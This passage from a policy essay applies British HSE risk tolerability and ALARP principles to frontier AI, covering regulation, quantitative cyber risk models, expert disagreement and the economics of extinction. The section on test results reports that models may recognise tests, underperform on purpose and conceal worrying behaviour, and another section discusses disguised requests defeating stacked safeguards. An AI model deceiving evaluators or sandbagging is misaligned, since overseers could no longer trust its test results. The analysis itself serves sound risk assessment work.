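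Limits for large accidents, by contrast, differ widely. In the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. For an accident of that size at fixed installations and in tunnels, the Swiss environment office set the unacceptable level at 1 in a billion per year, which is 100,000 times stricter. The worst failures of frontier AI would be large accidents, so an AI regulator who wanted to copy an existing limit would have to choose between figures that imply very different policies.

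Shipping regulators tried to derive a limit on risk from the benefits of an industry. They calculated how much economic value aviation produces per death it causes, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and her co-authors think this method would work badly for AI because revenue does not capture benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

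Other industries' rules are more useful as a guide to what a limit has to specify:

| What the limit must specify | Practice elsewhere | Difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | American launch rules once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three | A model's dangers are many and the list is incomplete |
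| Over what period | Aviation counts flight-hours, nuclear power counts reactor-years | A yearly limit could miss a weapons project that takes several years |
| Where the harm occurs | American nuclear goals cover people within 1 mile for individual risk and 50 miles for societal risk | Harm could occur anywhere |
| Compared with what | A reactor creates a new risk for its neighbours | Cyberattacks happened before AI, so only the increase should count |

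The most awkward problem concerns the last row. If a developer measures the increase in risk against a world in which its rivals have released similar models, it can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, and so can each rival. HSE faced a similar problem with the thousands of building proposals near hazardous plants, which were harmless individually but not in total. The effect could be worse with AI, because each company might take more risk if it expects the others to do so.

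### Company frameworks beside the three bands

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time of a later comparison, which scored them against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They show how little of an outsider's checklist the companies had publicly committed to, but they do not measure how dangerous the companies' models are, because a company can be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks typically contain no numerical limit on risk, although a stated tolerance for risk is the most important element of the British scheme.

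In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compared AI practice with international risk management standards. They found that emerging practice often departs from those standards and may even undermine them, and that most standards written for AI assume systems with one narrow purpose. Under the established process, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies and analyses particular dangers, and later compares its results with those criteria.

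In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation reduces a risk until it is acceptable. The British duty to reduce risk continues below the upper limit, so a developer could follow that process perfectly and still fall short of the duty.

| Part of the British scheme | Nearest part of a policy built on capability thresholds | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on risk | Ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards | Usually no figure for probability or deaths |
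| Duty to keep reducing risk below the limit | Safeguards listed for each threshold | The developer may go ahead once they are in place |
| Broadly acceptable band | Models below every threshold | Low ability, which is not the same as low risk |
| Gross disproportion | None built in | No rule for when a further safeguard costs too much |
| Limits on accidents with many deaths | Focus on large-scale harm | No relation between the size of a harm and its allowed frequency |
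| A regulator who can refuse permission | The company's own decision | No established outside check before release |

The frameworks therefore most closely resemble what HSE calls relevant good practice, since they match known dangers with known precautions. In an established industry, following good practice is enough for most decisions. HSE presumes that good practice strikes the right balance because the industry has had time to find that balance and a regulator has agreed to it. The frontier AI industry has not yet had that time, and no regulator has yet agreed that its practices strike the right balance.

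Google's 2018 AI principles come closer to a weighing test. Where there is a material risk of harm, Google promised to proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold. It also differs from ALARP, which is applied to one safeguard at a time, because it compares a product's total benefit with its total risk. In the case of nuclear power, HSE thought Parliament should make that overall judgement.

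### Who would hold the duty

British law puts the duty to control a risk on whoever creates it, and for AI at work that is already the employer. HSE holds that the 1974 Act covers AI like any other equipment, so an employer that lets an AI system steer forklift trucks in its warehouse must assess the danger to staff and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The employer can fence off the trucks or slow them down, but it can do very little about a flaw in the model, which only the developer can find.

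A duty aimed at the severe failures of frontier AI would therefore have to fall on developers. The wording of the 1974 Act might cover a developer that trains models in Britain, because the Act protects the public as well as workers. But *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law.

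Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a further problem because the developer cannot add new safeguards to published copies or take them back. The British duty continues for as long as the activity does, which is why the owners of old reactors must keep making practicable improvements. If ALARP applied to an open-weight release, the developer would have to do nearly all the weighing beforehand and consider safeguards that users could later remove. The committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in British policy.

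### Who would judge

Companies are starting to write safety cases, which British regulators have long required from the operators of reactors and oil platforms. In September 2026 OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training. Covering training makes sense because a model that might evade control could do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. On oil platforms, however, HSE has to accept the safety case before work can start. Review by an independent adviser is a weaker check, as the Nimrod crash showed.

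Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the technical skill to assess such a case, but it is not a regulator. It tests models with developers' permission, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calling for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

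Ministers have accepted part of this argument. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. None of the four principles sets a limit on risk, so the experts could check how well a company was managing its risks but would have no British standard for how much risk could remain.

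A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. The two positions are compatible only if verification comes through international agreement or with the developers' consent.

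The United States faces a similar choice. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary document, which Londono (2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. A rival proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and place independent examiners inside the companies. It is modelled on how the US government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

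Such hazard levels would take the choice of threshold away from the company, which is an improvement. They would still be closer to capability thresholds than to HSE's bands, because a laboratory's biosafety level depends on what it handles, not on its yearly risk of causing a death. An examiner could confirm that a developer had every safeguard listed for its level without asking, as HSE does, what more the developer could do.

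### A duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Several other gaps concern powers that HSE has had for decades in its own field, such as the power to stop a dangerous activity. The committee wants the government to combine five approaches: a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, specific rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

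In the report's summary, the duty is to "prevent harm", without "so far as is reasonably practicable" or any other qualification. Much would depend on whether Parliament added one. Under an unqualified duty, a developer would break the law whenever its model contributed to a harm, however careful it had been. With a product that millions of people use for many purposes, that would happen constantly. Either no developer could comply or the courts would have to set a limit themselves. The European Commission wanted something close to an unqualified duty for British employers, but lost in court.

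With the qualification, the duty would be much like the one in the 1974 Act. If Parliament also copied section 40, a developer facing prosecution would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be a powerful rule in AI, where developers hold nearly all the evidence. It would also expose careful developers to conviction if they could not quantify what a safeguard would have achieved, which nobody can yet do for most AI safeguards.

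The committee evidently expects some harm to remain, since it asks for definitions of acceptable harms and risks. Its two proposals depend on each other, as the limit and the duty do in HSE's framework.

### Whose consent

The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. Koessler and colleagues similarly think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and they mention public consultation as a way to involve the people affected. This follows the British pattern of public inquiries, consultation on the limits and a final say for Parliament.

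The pattern works because the people near a British reactor are mostly British voters. It never fit perfectly, since fallout from Chernobyl reached sheep farms in Wales whose owners had no say in Soviet reactor design. With frontier AI, risk across borders would be the normal case, because an engineered pandemic or a loss of control could kill people in any country, whichever government had approved the model. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and Britain less than 1%, so even a democratic decision in either country would leave out the great majority of the people at risk.

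HSE answered that the unwilling neighbour had a voice in the process even if the decision went against him, but a farmer in Kenya has no voice in either country's process. He may benefit from the models, as many people outside the countries that build them do, but using a translation app does not mean he agrees to a risk of catastrophe, and he would bear that risk even if he never used one. Kent had made the same complaint about the physicists at Brookhaven, who in effect decided for everyone on Earth what chance of disaster was small enough.

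A country cannot solve this by opting out. If Britain banned a foreign model, it would lose the benefits Reynolds wants to protect but still face nearly all of the risk from a pandemic that began elsewhere. A country that refuses a domestic reactor also gives up the benefits, but it avoids most of the danger.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Countries that signed could agree on a common limit, much as they already follow common advice on radiation doses. But the G20 leaves out most of the world's countries, and its members would have to agree on a limit when those set by British and Swiss officials for similar accidents differ by a factor of 100,000.

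## Whether the risk from an AI model can be placed in a band

A common limit would be of little use if nobody could tell whether a given model met it. HSE's tolerable band for the public runs from a 1 in 1,000,000 to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. To place an AI model above, below or inside that band, an assessor has to estimate how often the model will contribute to a death.

It is easier to show that a risk is too high than that it is low enough. A model can do harm in many ways, and the risks add up:

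$$R = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n,$$

where each $f$ is a person's yearly risk of death from one of them. Suppose an assessor studies only biological attacks and finds that the model's help adds 1 in 5,000 to everyone's yearly risk. The model is then in the intolerable band, whatever the other terms are. If the assessor instead finds 1 in 5,000,000, the model could still be in any of the three bands, because a danger that nobody studied might be far larger. One well-supported scenario can condemn a model, but clearing it takes a good argument that no important scenario is missing.

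### How a risk model works

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to calculate such risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each scenario names an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal group that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. The expected damage in a year is

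$$R = A \times T \times P \times D,$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $T$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. Modest changes compound in this formula. If AI raised all four factors by half, the damage would be five times as large.

To estimate $P$, the modellers split the attack into steps that must all succeed, and ask how likely each step is to succeed if the one before it did. These are some of their figures for the attack on a small company, without AI:

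| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running hostile software | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Spreading to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |

With the most likely values, an attacker completes the first three steps $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of the time. With the low values the figure is about 1%, and with the high values 73%. Chance alone would rarely make all three estimates too high, but an expert who underrates small companies' defences will probably overestimate the attacker's success at every step. Murray and colleagues therefore keep each expert's numbers together. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible losses.

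The next task is to estimate how much AI changes each factor. There is little direct data on this, so the modellers started from results on two sets of tests, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 best guesses with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. SaferAI's shorter account, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, puts this at $10,000 and eight weeks for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used an AI model to simulate five different experts.

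The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, spying by the most capable states and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason for the fall was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which lowered the average by removing some of the rare, very costly outcomes, so at least part of the fall came from the method.

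In the small-company scenario, where the simulated experts could be checked against human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

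A tenfold error is half the width of HSE's tolerable band for the public on a logarithmic scale. The SaferAI figures also measure money, not deaths, so even a perfect estimate would not place a model in a band. The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that attackers get past all of the developer's safeguards and that victims' defences never improve, but understates it by leaving out entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

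Calculating how much damage AI adds to cybercrime requires subtracting a baseline figure for what cybercrime costs, and that baseline is disputed. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 estimates and warns that security companies may have a commercial reason to inflate theirs.

### What a rough estimate can settle

Some decisions can be made without estimating a risk precisely enough to place it in a band. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer and destroy data. Two such worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. They argue that one technical step is much harder than the rest and keeps most hackers from launching an attack on this scale. They asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen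 if an AI that anyone could download without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers complete that step within three months.

The risk model put the extra damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents were asked directly about the overall risk, their answers suggested a three- to fivefold increase. A reader of SaferAI's essay had objected that experts would do better if asked for the yearly damage directly, instead of having dozens of their guesses multiplied together. The two methods agreed on the rough size of the risk, although respondents disagreed sharply about parts of it, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two methods relied on many of the same people.

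Suppose that keeping such a model off the open internet would cost $100 million a year and halve the extra damage. The benefit would be between $500 million and $5 billion, so ALARP would require the restriction anywhere in that range, and the developer would not need to know which band the model was in. But if the restriction prevented only 1% of the damage, the benefit would be between $10 million and $100 million, and whether ALARP required it would depend on the damage estimate and the disproportion factor. Halstead and Righetti's respondents mostly expected restrictions to help but disagreed widely about how much.

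### Why the estimates are mostly lower bounds

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. It concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. Murray is a co-author, so some of the criticism comes from people who build risk models.

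They concluded that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because modellers can study only a few scenarios and have no objective way to tell when they have studied enough. The problem is worst for loss of control, which has no past cases to learn from. A lower bound can help find the most dangerous scenario or choose between safeguards, but a regulator who wants to declare a model safe enough needs an upper bound.

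Most models also assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps of an attack become easier together. Correcting for this is laborious because a model with $n$ factors has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might be linked, or 45 pairs for ten factors. Each link needs another number that nobody has measured, and the added uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

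Engineers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. The AI catastrophes that worry people have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented, but researchers can still test parts of an AI risk model. For example, they might give novice hackers access to an AI, measure how many complete one step of an attack, and compare the result with experts' predictions. This would show whether the estimated probability for that step was reasonable, but not whether the scenario was complete.

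Participants expected the field to need several competing risk models. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, the ranking is still useful. It helps more with the duty to reduce risk than with placing the risk in a band, because a developer can start with the safeguard that ranks first in every model. The ranking does not show when the developer can stop adding safeguards, because that depends on how much risk each one removes.

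These weaknesses carry over into any limit derived from a risk model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers choose a tolerated level of risk and then calculate how strong the safeguards must be at each level of AI ability. Once a developer has fixed any two of tolerated risk, safeguard strength and AI ability, the risk model determines the third. If the risk model leaves out half of the risk, the calculated safeguards will be too weak, even if every calculation is correct.

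Campos and colleagues illustrate the form of such a limit with a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That chance is 500 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people, although the damage might kill nobody.

### How far the experts disagree

Opinions about how likely an AI catastrophe is differ far more than estimates of cyberattack damage do. Some experts believe AI systems will never be able to escape human control, which would put the chance close to zero. Greenblatt thought a 7% chance might remain even after heavy investment in safety and international coordination. Collman, Rogero and Brewer think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's level of understanding. Their essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, appeared in a series from the Machine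 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but they speak only for themselves.

These opinions do not all answer the same question. Greenblatt's figure is for existential risk, which usually includes disasters that some people survive, and Collman and colleagues' judgement depends on someone building superintelligence. But they are far enough apart to show what disagreement does to a verdict. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the danger is spread evenly over the next 30 years:

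| Chance of catastrophe in 30 years | Yearly risk to each person | Place on HSE's scale for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 44 | Intolerable |
| 7% | 1 in 410 | Intolerable |
| 0.3% | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of the tolerable band |
| 0.003% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band |

On these assumptions, anyone who puts the chance above about 1 in 330 has to call the risk intolerable, and only someone confident that the chance is below about 1 in 33,000 can call the risk broadly acceptable. Informed people hold both views, so the band depends on whom the regulator asks.

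Combining the opinions does not remove the problem, because the band can depend on whether the regulator uses the average or the median. If nine experts answer zero and the tenth answers 7%, the average is 0.7%, or about 1 in 4,300 a year, which is intolerable, but the median is zero, which is broadly acceptable.

The figures also describe AI as a whole, whereas a regulator has to judge one model at a time. If a 7% risk were divided equally among 100 models, each would add a risk of about 1 in 41,000 a year and fall in the tolerable band, although their combined risk would be far above the limit. HSE's limit for chemical sites has the same weakness, because it applies to each site separately.

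Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the pace of technological change. That pace shows no sign of slowing, so more research might not narrow the disagreement.

### Why test results carry over poorly

For reactor software, about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Someone could run that many trials on an AI model, but the result might not apply to the model people use next year, to the attacks they will try, or to how the model behaves outside a test.

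Developers release new models every few months, and each release weakens the evidence from the last. In a survey finished in January 2026, Halstead and Righetti described an ability and asked when AI would reach it. The median expert answered 2031, and the median forecaster 2029. Later in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so much better at attacking software that Halstead and Righetti called both forecasts conservative. Jackson and colleagues want risk models updated whenever a much more capable AI appears, but participants in their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

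Unlike pumps and valves, attackers also respond to safeguards. If a filter blocks one way of asking for help, they look for another. Collman and colleagues point out that against such an attacker, covering 99% of the weaknesses may stop only 1% of the attacks. A persistent attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 700 attempts has about an even chance of getting through.

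Workshop participants also raised the possibility that a model could recognise when it is being tested. Collman and colleagues add that a highly capable model could probably hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose. Researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was trying to conceal it. If models hide their abilities, tests would be least reliable for the most capable ones, which are also the most likely to pose an extreme risk.

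A new model that misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests. The difference is large for an assessor choosing a band. Suppose a model completes 30,000 trials without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 3,000 trials are informative, and they support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials show nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

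A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model attacks a computer system during a test, the assessor knows that it can do so under those conditions, however many other tests it passes. But the result does not give the yearly risk from ordinary use, especially if the testers switched off safeguards that most users cannot switch off.

### Three safeguards and one shared weakness

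Suppose that a developer uses three safeguards. One trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, a second filters its answers, and a third watches accounts for suspicious behaviour. Each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attack is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that in 2% of attacks one cause defeats all three, perhaps a way of disguising requests that none of them can detect. In the other 98% they fail independently as before. The chance that an attack gets through becomes

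$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021,$$

or about 1 in 50. The shared weakness makes the system about 20 times worse, although it affects only a small fraction of attacks.

It also changes which improvement is worth buying:

| Safeguards | If failures are independent | If one cause defeats every safeguard in 2% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34 |
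| Three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 48 |
| Four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

With the shared weakness, a fourth safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. If the weakness were halved, so that it affected only 1% of attacks, about 1 in 91 attacks would get past the three safeguards. This would remove 11 times as much risk as adding the fourth safeguard. A developer who assumed the safeguards failed independently could choose the less effective improvement and still appear to comply with ALARP.

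AI safeguards may well fail together. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that refusals and access controls would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and that sophisticated ones could probably get around them. If so, the attacker's skill is a common cause of failure. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculation because determined attackers could get past most of them. Safeguards built on the same AI model may also share its blind spots.

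These judgements do not show whether the shared weakness affects 2% of attacks or 0.02%. A developer could measure the share by running the same attacks against every safeguard and recording which safeguards each attack gets past. Of 10,000 attacks, three independent safeguards that each miss 10% should let about 10 through. If 200 got through, the developer would know that the failures were linked and could look for the cause. But this test would find only the weaknesses that the testers' attacks exploit.

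### Whether to use the numbers anyway

SaferAI uses the history of nuclear power to argue for numerical risk estimates. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for some of the findings. But the study had found that apparently minor failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks and explosions that regulators had concentrated on, and an accident of this kind happened at Three Mile Island that year. SaferAI argues that a published estimate lets critics challenge a particular assumption, whereas a company can interpret a phrase such as "meaningful assistance" however it needs to.

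The comparison is a stronger reason to publish rough estimates than to rely on them. The reactor study was useful because engineers treated it as a list of weaknesses to investigate. They also had failure records for many of the parts, and a reactor changes little from year to year. SaferAI has not yet checked its AI estimates against real incidents.

Insurers might help to estimate the damage. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying for AI an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses were more than $240 billion. More than 90% of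 the relevant insurers usually respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This would improve estimates of severity but not of probability, because the insurers are told to assume that the attack happens. A loss of $240 billion has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $240,000 a year if it is 1 in 1,000,000. The official who writes the scenario has already decided that it is worth considering, so it is hard to see how the discipline of insurance would play down implausible disasters, as Carpenter and colleagues expect. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends a national database of AI incidents because insurers cannot set prices without knowing how often losses occur. Carpenter and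 colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could set off other disasters.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish more of these calculations. They complain that safety frameworks cover the dangers a company has thought of and implicitly treat all others as small. They reviewed five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none set out a process for estimating total risk, including the risk from dangers that nobody has identified. They want companies to put a number on those unidentified dangers too, even if the number is a guess. A company that had to write down 1 in 1,000,000 would at least have to defend it. But they give no figure for their own view that disaster is the most likely outcome, and argue that nobody should need a formal assessment to see it.

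*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an essay that collects failure limits from other industries, raises the opposite worry, that regulation will lead AI companies to produce "fake low probabilities" supported by clever experiments. It argues that great caution matters more than a well-calibrated estimate. Some claims are easy to judge against the limits it collects. An American highway bridge, for instance, should have no more than about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failing in 75 years. A 7% chance of an existential catastrophe is about 300 times higher, so even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still exceed the bridge limit.

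This suggests treating high and low estimates differently. If a careful study of a few scenarios puts a model's risk far above the limit, a regulator can act on it, because the omitted scenarios can only add to the risk. A low estimate deserves more suspicion, especially if it comes from the company that wants to release the model. The same essay also endorses ALARP, which would require the company to keep adding reasonable safeguards even if its low estimate were right.

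## What the duty would require when the harm could be human extinction

For a chemical works, the gross disproportion test compares two ordinary sums of money. If the harm is human extinction, the test can give almost any result, depending on the value placed on that loss and how much the safeguard reduces its probability.

### What happens if the harm is infinite

Feakins and colleagues think ALARP makes it easier to deal with a harm whose severity seems infinite. On their account, a developer might deploy the model anyway if it judges the burden of reducing the risk further to be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

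A developer can only reach that judgement if the harm is finite. It may refuse a safeguard when $C > kB$, where $C$ is the cost, $k$ the disproportion factor and $B$ the benefit. The benefit is

$$B = \Delta p \times S,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and $S$ is the severity. If $S$ is infinite, so is $B$, however small the reduction, and no cost can exceed it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that had any effect at all. Not building the model is one of them, so the duty becomes a ban.

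Even the ban is justified only if AI cannot also reduce the danger. If a model might prevent an extinction, perhaps by helping to stop an engineered pandemic, then refusing to build it also carries an infinite expected loss, and comparing the two losses cannot show which choice is better.

ALARP therefore helps only after someone has put a finite value on extinction. Feakins and colleagues leave the decision about remaining risk to the "risk owner", which for a frontier model would normally be the developer. Unless a regulator set the value, one company would choose it for everyone alive.

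### The price of one chance in a million

British practice suggests a starting value. At £2 million per life, slightly below HSE's current figure, 8 billion lives come to £16,000 trillion. A safeguard that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £16 \text{ billion}$$

before any disproportion factor. Now take a safeguard that costs £50 billion, and let the reduction be a hundred times smaller or larger:

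| Cut in the probability of extinction | Benefit | Benefit times 10 | Must the developer pay £50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | £160 million | £1.6 billion | No |
| 1 in 1 million | £16 billion | £160 billion | Only if the factor is above about 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion | Yes, with any factor |

The disproportion factor matters only in the middle row, although lawyers and regulators have argued about it for decades. The probability matters far more, but nobody can say which row describes a particular piece of alignment research.

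It is easier to start with a safeguard's cost and calculate how much it must reduce the probability of extinction to justify that cost. With no disproportion factor, the £50 billion safeguard breaks even if it cuts the probability by 1 in 320,000. With a factor of 10, it needs a cut of only 1 in 3.2 million. A £10 million safeguard, with the same factor, needs a cut of only 1 in 16 billion, so a developer that takes extinction seriously at all could hardly refuse it. The method gives a clear answer for cheap safeguards with a plausible mechanism, but a poor one for expensive measures such as a long delay.

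The value of the loss is also open to argument. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which would make every benefit in the table several times larger. Counting future generations could increase the loss much more. About 130 million people are born each year. If future lives are discounted at 1.5% a year, the rate HSE uses for safety benefits, they add the equivalent of about 9 billion present lives and roughly double the total. Without discounting, Kent's figure of $10^{17}$ future lives makes the loss more than 12 million times larger. The £50 billion safeguard would then break even if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 4 trillion, and the duty would again be close to a ban.

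### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists faced the same difficulty in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) asked how much people should give up now to protect themselves against a disaster of unknown size. His "dismal theorem" shows that the answer can be unlimited even if nobody assumes that the harm is infinite.

Analysts who model outcomes with a bell curve have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. To account for their uncertainty about the width, they can average over many possible bell curves, including very wide ones. Extreme disasters are vanishingly rare on a single bell curve, but the average has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

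Economists usually assume that losing a pound hurts more the poorer you are. Weitzman's model makes this assumption, and in it the harm from a shock grows exponentially with the shock's size, while the probability falls only as a power of the size. For example, suppose a shock of size $s$ does harm $e^s$ and has a probability proportional to $1/s^{10}$. The product of these two expressions is about 0.000002 at $s = 10$ but about 53,000 at $s = 50$, and it keeps growing. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them stops the product from growing at large enough $s$.

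Weitzman gets a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a number $\lambda$, the value of survival as a multiple of a year's consumption. With the risk aversion he considers plausible, people who face a probability $q$ of a life-ending catastrophe would give up a share

$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1 + q\lambda}$$

of their consumption to avoid it. For a probability of 0.5%, the results are:

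| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman thought 100 was about right for one person's life, and that the value for civilisation was presumably much higher. The 83% figure was his own example. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the cap, and he thought no one knew what it should be.

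He listed "runaway computer systems" and strangelets among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but thought climate change more worrying. His reasons suggest that a possible catastrophe is more worrying when we have no past evidence to limit our uncertainty about it. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, which limits the uncertainty about the next one. Genetically modified crops have no such record, but natural selection has already acted on countless mutations without producing a plant that takes over the world. We have neither kind of evidence about advanced AI, so by this test it belongs with climate change.

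### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought that the theorem depended on special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss is unlimited, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He took this as a sign that the assumption of unlimited loss was wrong, since societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He proposed treating the worst outcome as an extremely large but finite loss.

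He also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't produce the result. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, and a number $\alpha$ measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite whenever

$$k + 2 - \alpha > 0.$$

It is finite with $k = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2.5$ but not with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 3.5$. Nordhaus checked historical collapses in consumption and found their tail too thin for the theorem to apply. This offers some reassurance about economic disasters, but no historical database could include human extinction.

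His most useful point for ALARP is that the theorem does not include policy. Even an infinite expected loss makes no difference to a decision if no available action would change the worst outcomes. The duty likewise depends on what a safeguard changes, so a developer should ask whether a filter or a delay would affect the extinction scenario. Many safeguards may not, but developers can always affect that scenario by not building the model, so they cannot use this point to ignore the risk of extinction.

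Nordhaus and Weitzman both arrive at a finite loss but disagree about how reassuring that is. For AI, Weitzman's argument is stronger, because the value of survival and the probability of extinction are both so uncertain.

### Growth against extinction

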